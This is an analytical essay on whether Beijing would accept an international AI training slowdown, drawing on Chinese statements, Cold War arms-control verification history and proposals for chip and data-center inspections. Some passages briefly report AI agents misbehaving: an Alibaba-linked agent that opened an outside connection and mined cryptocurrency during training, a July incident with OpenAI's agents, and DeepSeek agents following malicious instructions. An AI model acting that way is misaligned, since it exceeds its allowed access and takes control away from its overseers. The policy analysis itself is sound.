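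But Chen's list of six risks does not include people losing control of AI, judging by the summary on the financial website JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The list includes foreign restrictions that keep advanced technology from other countries, and warfare, in which Chen expected the side with the better algorithms to gain the initiative. The essay's opening, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026*, calls AI a strategic industry and innovation its "primary driving force."

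Two months later Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a much starker warning, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). It argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

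The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. The proposed remedies are mild. An excerpt on Qiushi's website calls for firm safety limits but also room to experiment, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, which might build trust but would not slow a training run.

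In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, another commentary on the same website, the Party writer Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Zhong treated loss of control as a real possibility and urged leading companies to be careful, but opposed a halt, insisting that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Zhong blamed the incident on America's market-driven approach to regulation.

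Chinese scientists can warn about AI in public, at least in general terms. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, met foreign colleagues in London. They agreed on a joint statement warning that groups with limited technical skills could acquire some of the hacking abilities of governments within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). So the leadership has advisers who understand the problem.

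### Reasons to keep building

Beijing is counting on AI for economic growth. Its AI Plus program is meant to spread the technology to factories, laboratories, hospitals and government offices, and provinces have added their own targets. Liaoning, a northeastern province known for heavy industry, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. But AI Plus is mostly about putting models to use, which Barnett's plan would still allow. This weakens the economic argument against a slowdown, since many Chinese companies could become more productive for years without a more capable model.

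Military rivalry is a stronger reason to continue. Chen wrote in Qiushi in April 2026 that military AI was becoming a key front in great-power competition, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that Chen's essay also listed the technology contest among six kinds of threat to China, along with terrorism, separatism and espionage. Leaders who see the contest this way would have to trust their rivals a great deal before slowing AI development.

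Competition among Chinese developers adds to the pressure to keep training, because any company that stopped alone would help the others. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all build advanced models. In early 2026 Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan in Lunar New Year giveaways to attract people to its Qwen app, and Tencent promised 1 billion to promote its own chatbot. Z.ai had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, so it also had investors to satisfy.

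Centralized control should help most with China's own developers. Beijing could order them all to slow down together, so that none lost customers to a Chinese rival. American AI companies wanted their government to coordinate them in a similar way, and it refused. Beijing has the power but has instead used its influence to defend its companies. In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said some Chinese models were already in the lead, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET.

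Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that places K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 close to the American frontier, although they are free to download and much cheaper to run. If Beijing later decided K3 was dangerous, it could punish Moonshot and prevent the next release, but people abroad would keep their copies.

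Open models have become a source of influence for China. Nearly 200 American startups asked Washington not to cut off access to them, and China's commerce ministry cited the request in its July statement. The October export proposal would make releasing such models easier than many other exports. Beijing has therefore been encouraging open releases, which it would be less able to undo than any other kind.

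### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei's first essay, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the American calls for a slowdown. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) and Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development and offered no alternative way to limit its pace.

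The commerce ministry's reaction is less clear. Stan reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the ministry had said almost the same thing on September 9, three days before the essay appeared. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it was then responding to American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. Stan's article probably attached that earlier remark to the wrong event. If so, the remark is poor evidence of the ministry's view on slowing AI.

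The September 9 statement was also less hostile than the quotation suggests. In it, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said that China wanted constructive talks on AI risks, which the two presidents had already agreed to hold (*商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断*, 2026).

The argument resumed on December 2, two days after Amodei and Altman published new proposals. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen said that "Development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on a South China Morning Post report. Gao heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. These roles make Gao influential, but advisers do not set policy. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and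 market forces should determine the speed of development. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), quoted speakers on cooperation and did not mention the dispute.

Gao did allow for restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. This exception is significant because self-improving AI might do both. But Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who moderated the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. Officials applying Gao's rule might therefore not recognize a forbidden system until a company had trained it.

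### Tegmark's prediction and the evidence so far

Tegmark predicted that the Chinese leadership would avoid building artificial general intelligence because it wanted to stay in control. If that motive drove policy, Beijing would probably have begun to restrict training, or at least to require tests for loss of control before a company used a powerful new model internally. More than three years after the meeting that Tegmark described, Beijing's main rules still apply to services offered to the public. Kendra Schaefer's forecast that Beijing would try to dominate the technology while restricting its use at home has held up better.

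Tegmark's defenders could answer that Beijing was rejecting an American plan rather than restraint itself. Hardly any government would accept a limit on the terms Amodei offered. He wanted China to join a slowdown eventually, but he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. His essay warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

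Beijing has accepted a narrower limit that applied equally to the United States. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China gave up little by agreeing, and neither country had to abandon a technology it was developing. Still, the agreement suggests that Beijing will discuss AI limits with a rival if both sides accept the same ones.

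American hostility explains the September response well, but it does not explain why Beijing has not set limits in its own interest. Tegmark claimed that the Party would want them even if the United States did not exist. Nobody can test that claim, and with the United States as a rival, Beijing's fear of falling behind may be outweighing its fear of losing control.

Beijing may also be waiting for stronger proof. The incident that prompted alarm on Qiushi's website involved American models, and no Chinese model has publicly caused a comparable disaster. If a Chinese model broke into government computers or helped people organize against the Party, the leadership might shut down its developer overnight. The speed of the Wuhan lockdown makes that believable, but the delay before it is just as relevant, because stopping a developer after its model had spread would accomplish much less. Tegmark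 may well be right about what the Party fears, but so far that fear has led to censorship and monitoring and has not slowed frontier training.

### Who could expose a hidden failure

If Chinese leaders will act only on proof, someone has to provide it. Chinese researchers have already disclosed at least one worrying incident. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper that a team linked to Alibaba posted in late 2025, described an AI agent that, during training and without instructions to do so, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of its chips to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud security system detected the unusual traffic. The researchers included the incident in a long paper about how they had built the model, which suggests that they did not think disclosing it was too dangerous.

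They might have been more cautious after an accident that did serious harm. DeepSeek employees whose work could count as a state secret would risk prosecution for describing it, and those without passports could not easily leave the country first. Lao Dongyan lost a social media account for criticizing government surveillance, a subject that was already public. An engineer who revealed a secret failure at a national champion would take a much greater risk.

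Foreign researchers can find some faults in open-weight models without a whistleblower, because anyone can download and test the models. In September 2025 an American government testing center reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The center had a national interest in criticizing Chinese models, but others could repeat its tests. Such testing does not help with models that a company keeps for itself or with accidents that happen before release.

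Chinese journalists still expose some corporate wrongdoing. In July 2024 The Beijing News revealed that tanker trucks were carrying cooking oil after hauling fuel, without anyone cleaning the tanks. The story embarrassed a large state-owned company, and the central government ordered an investigation. A reporter could follow those trucks along public roads, but exposing a failure in a data center would require documents or a source inside the company, and censors could remove the article within hours. Wang writes that censors have already suppressed milder articles, including some about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world.

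Courts sometimes rule against technology companies. Wang describes a recent ruling that a company could not use AI taking over an employee's job as grounds for firing them. That case required no secret evidence, and protecting workers suited the government's aims. A lawsuit over a concealed AI accident would be much harder to win. The General Motors fault came to light because plaintiffs could demand the company's internal documents, and Chinese plaintiffs have less power to do this than American ones. Xi's government has also imprisoned many of the lawyers most willing to take on powerful opponents.

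This leaves the government's own inspectors. The monitoring platform that Chen proposed could alert the leadership to problems faster than a journalist or judge could, but it would still depend partly on what developers chose to report.

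## Soviet promises on germ weapons and nuclear tests, and the problem of trusting AI restraint

Even if Beijing ordered its AI developers to stop training new models and they obeyed, Washington would have little reason to hold back American companies unless it believed the training had stopped. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union made several promises of military restraint to the United States. It signed a ban on germ weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history. It also paused nuclear testing twice. Nobody has found evidence of secret Soviet explosions during those pauses, but neither pause led directly to a lasting halt.

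### Germ weapons after the 1972 ban

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He asked for nothing in return. Germ weapons were unpredictable in battle, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and officials did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap way of killing as many people as nuclear weapons could. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and cancer researchers took over part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the old program.

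Despite the president's order, the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. But this was a small remnant, and a committee of elected senators exposed it in 1975, within a few years of the order.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

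Around 1973 the Soviet leadership expanded its germ weapons program under Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Lysenko's long dominance had left Soviet biology far behind, and leading scientists used the promise of new weapons to get money for modern genetics. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said it had more than 30,000 staff. He said they developed antibiotic-resistant plague and prepared to produce smallpox by the ton.

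In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. When the American government asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The KGB took the hospital's records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the United States to give up germ weapons, at first found the meat story plausible. He could not take a team to the city until 1992. Two years later, he and his colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

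American satellites could photograph Soviet laboratories, but a tank for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccine, and both fit in an ordinary building. The West learned the size of Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the program, but about 16 years passed before a senior insider got out and described it.

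British and American leaders pressed Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 he let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw chambers for testing germ sprays, but their hosts evaded questions and denied everything. The following year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged that his country had inherited an illegal program and that the army had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the city's Communist Party chief. Russia agreed to further visits, but these broke down within a few years, and the army never opened its germ laboratories to foreign inspectors.

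Soviet officials didn't believe that the United States had halted its germ weapons program either. Alibek wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon was lying. In December 1991 Alibek toured Fort Detrick and three other American sites, found no sign of a weapons program, and changed his mind. He says the delegation officially reported finding one anyway. American double agents may have added to the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used them to convince Moscow that a secret American program survived.

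The United States had largely kept its promise, and it had a free press and a Congress that controlled the army's budget, but the Soviets it most needed to convince still thought it was cheating. A democratic government that honestly paused AI development could not count on its openness to persuade Beijing. Chinese officials would probably want to send inspectors too.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

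Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than germ laboratories. They shake the ground, and in the open air they scatter radioactive debris around the world. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a monitoring network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

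President Eisenhower offered to stop testing from October 31, when negotiations on a permanent ban were to begin. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or the monitoring network, while diplomats argued about inspections.

Confidence in the network fell during the talks. New measurements suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavern could look up to 300 times smaller than it was. The two sides also hadn't agreed on what counted as a test. From 1960, scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico secretly conducted dozens of experiments in which a chain reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive. American officials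 considered these experiments permissible, but Moscow didn't know about them and might have disagreed.

At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded the first bomb on September 1 and more than 50 others within about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. Preparing so many tests must have taken months, yet the announcement surprised President Kennedy. In 1962, he vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

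The Soviet Union had not needed to cheat, because the pause covered only explosions. Its scientists could design new bombs and prepare the test sites while honoring it. A pause that covered only AI training runs would have the same weakness. A government could stockpile chips, improve its training methods and start an enormous run on the day it withdrew. This is another reason for a pause to include research and chip production, as Barnett proposes.

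In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from its own territory or from international waters. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

Gorbachev began the second pause on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. President Reagan refused. His officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. They wanted to keep developing new warheads and missile defenses, and argued that a ban would be too hard to verify.

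Gorbachev answered that last objection by letting Americans in. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July American seismologists were recording vibrations in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the Semipalatinsk test site, in a region long closed to foreigners. A leader with few checks on his power could open a military zone within weeks. The American government took longer to let Soviet scientists set up similar equipment near its test site in Nevada.

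The stations in Kazakhstan showed that seismologists could detect smaller explosions than many American officials had assumed, because the rock there carried high-frequency vibrations well and there was little background noise. The agreement also undermined the claim that Moscow would never allow foreign monitors on its soil. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to ban all but the smallest American tests for a year, if the Soviet Union accepted monitoring and didn't test either. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

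The American scientists' access did not change Reagan's policy. The United States tested more than 20 times during the Soviet pause, and Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987. The scientists had to turn off their instruments during Soviet tests, so they could monitor the quiet periods but not measure the explosions. Reagan's government had refused to join the pause more because it wanted to test its own weapons than because it thought Gorbachev was testing secretly, and better verification can't make a government join a halt it doesn't want.

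It helped once both governments wanted a more limited agreement. In 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons.

### Whether a government's word is worth more in a democracy

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why foreigners believe some governments more than others. He argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home, which he called an audience cost. Leaders who expect this loss have a reason not to bluff, so foreigners should take their threats more seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies had an advantage because voters could remove a leader who backed down.

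The same reasoning can apply to promises. Suppose a leader has promised to stop large training runs, would gain G by secretly continuing, and would lose A if people at home found out. If the probability of exposure is q, the leader does better by keeping the promise only if qA is greater than G. If A is five times G, the chance of exposure must be more than 20 percent. Soviet citizens had almost no chance of learning about Biopreparat, so it hardly mattered how angry they would have been.

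Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats also have an audience, made up of generals or senior party members who can remove them. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and one of their complaints was his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Such an audience makes a leader's threats more believable only if its members can act together, dislike it when the leader backs down, and are visible to foreigners. Weeks studied how often countries met a military challenge with force, assuming they would resist less if they believed the challenger was serious. By that measure, single-party states did about as well as democracies, while personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls the party and the police, did worse.

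China is a single-party state, but it has become more personalist. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and filled the top leadership with allies in 2022. Fewer people could now punish him for breaking a promise, and foreigners can see little of what those people think.

Critics doubt that audience costs matter much in any regime. In a 2011 paper on historical crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical evidence the next year. The standard data on military disputes, which Weeks also used, include many incidents in which nobody made a threat. When Downes and Sechser used lists of actual threats, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other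 countries.

A promise to slow AI would be an even harder case for the theory, because voters may not mind if their government breaks a promise to a rival to get ahead. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. His supporters had wanted him to leave, and his predecessor had made the promise. China's leaders would have to consider that an American president who agreed to slow AI might be replaced by one who had campaigned against the deal. The research gives neither government a good reason to rely on the other's word.

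### How much an inspection should change a rival's mind

Inspections can make up for missing trust, but the value of a clean report depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is keeping to a training limit. Inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching any cheating, never raise a false alarm, and report that they found nothing.

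Imagine 100 such situations. In 50 of them China is complying, so the inspectors find nothing. In the other 50 it is cheating, and the inspectors miss 10 of the violations. They therefore find nothing in 60 situations, and China is complying in 50 of those, or 83 percent. If the inspectors could catch only 20 percent of cheating, they would miss 40 violations. China would then be complying in 50 of the 90 situations where they found nothing, or 56 percent, which is only slightly higher than the original guess of 50 percent.

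In general, if p is the initial belief in compliance and d is the chance of catching a cheat, the belief after a clean report is p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − d)). The result depends heavily on p. A government that initially put the chance of compliance at only 20 percent, as a suspicious Soviet official might have in the 1980s, would raise it to just 56 percent after a clean report, even with the better inspectors.

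Repeated inspections are more likely to catch a violation if each has an independent chance of finding it. Seven inspections that each have a 20 percent chance have a combined chance of about 80 percent. But returning to the same buildings doesn't help if the violation is somewhere else. If half of all likely cheating would happen at sites that inspectors are barred from entering, then an observer who starts out thinking compliance is 50 percent likely could not become more than 67 percent confident of it, no matter how many inspections found nothing.

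### Checking chips, data centers and people

In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with an international limit on AI training. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. The main advantage of using several at once is that a cheater would have to get past all of them. But much of the technology does not exist yet, and what does exist has had little testing against a government determined to defeat it.

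Barnett built his plan on a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for breaking it. But as training methods improve, a run below the limit would produce a more capable model.

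Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. Factory records would cover new chips, and sales and customs records would cover many of the older ones. Barnett suggests that future chips should work only if their location can be verified, with no way to switch the feature off. Chips made in Taiwan for American companies would be the easiest to count. Huawei's chips increasingly come from Chinese factories, so Washington would need access to those factories or would have to accept China's figures.

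At a registered data center, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the list and look for missing machines. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a tamper-proof fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If the developer had hidden a run, some fingerprints would not match any run in its records.

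Inspectors could detect a large forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for the run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the probability that they miss every chip used for the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If they find nothing, someone who started at even odds that the country was complying should become about 95 percent confident that it is. Large training runs are unusually easy to catch by sampling because they use so many chips at once. But if the 10,000 chips are missing from the registry, the sample can't include any of them, however many registered chips inspectors check.

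If neither side trusts the monitoring devices, governments could switch off or disconnect their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, as Barnett notes. This would be much harder to fake, but it would deprive people of the AI models they already use, so governments are unlikely to choose it except in an emergency.

Barnett suggests interviewing researchers, which could reveal work done away from known chips, especially if inspectors compared their answers. But Biopreparat's scientists had cover stories ready and stuck to them when foreigners visited. Pasechnik told the truth only after he had reached Britain, and Chinese AI researchers who have had to hand in their passports would find it harder to defect as he did.

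A secret AI program might be harder to hide than Biopreparat was, because so few people can advance the frontier that a government might not be able to recruit them without somebody noticing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. There would be no similar gap in the journals if AI systems did the research themselves, because no scientists would have to stop publishing.

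Military sites are the biggest gap in all these plans. Armies already use AI chips, and a government might refuse to let inspectors into its bases whether or not it was hiding a training run there. It could also have a classified research program. Barnett thinks satellite images, power use and purchase records could partly replace inspections. Those methods should work fairly well for 100,000 chips and less well for 10,000, whose power use might not stand out at a big base.

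Barnett also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That is encouraging, but the inspectors counted missiles, bombers and submarines, most of which satellites had already found. A hidden cluster of chips is more like the germ laboratories that the Russian army kept closed to outsiders.

### The talks between Trump and Xi in 2026

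Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI risks, although neither has agreed to inspections or to a slower pace. On September 20, 2026, before Xi's state visit to the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Trump was still resisting calls to slow AI development, saying a slowdown would help China catch up.

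The two governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese government used "AI." The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but the two sides also agreed to improve communication between their militaries. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

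Exactly 40 years earlier, on September 26, 1986, governments had responded to Chernobyl by adopting a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Unlike fallout, an AI accident may be undetectable from abroad, so if China reports nothing through the new channel, Washington won't know whether an accident has happened. The channel would be most useful for an incident that both governments wanted to contain, such as AI agents spreading across networks in both countries.

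Bessent said in November that the two governments also planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but he announced no start date for the alert channel and did not explain how officials would handle the alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

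Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which would extend the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation." The narrower wording could exclude most of what armies do with AI. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military pledge, but reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

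Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector could watch an officer press a button without learning whether the officer had made a decision or simply approved whatever the computer recommended. That difficulty also makes the pledge easy to make, so it reveals little about whether either leader would accept a limit that the other could check.

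EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. For now, Trump is more openly hostile to international limits than Xi, although Xi has not offered to slow anything either.

### A bargain over chips

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and use that threat to win a deal in which both countries slow down.

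Unlike Amodei's plan, a bargain like Salib's would give Beijing something in return for its restraint. It also wouldn't depend on Chinese leaders fearing AI as much as Tegmark expects them to.

A threat of this kind works only if it comes with a believable promise. Beijing has to think that Washington will hold back Chinese developers if China refuses a slowdown and will leave them alone if it agrees. The United States has made the threat credible. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. But it made no public offer to lift those restrictions in exchange for a slowdown. If Beijing expects the controls to tighten whatever China does, it has no reason to make concessions.

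The American advantage may also shrink. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought China's chips were probably many years behind. The better China gets at making chips, the less it will need to fear American chip controls, and the more of its chips will come from factories that only its own government can inspect. A bargain would therefore be easier to strike and to verify while China still needs foreign chips.

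The Chinese government would want proof from the United States too. Because Trump opposes slowing down, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that he would let American companies keep developing frontier AI in classified data centers. To reassure them, the United States would have to give Chinese inspectors the kind of access that the Russian army refused to give the Americans and the British.
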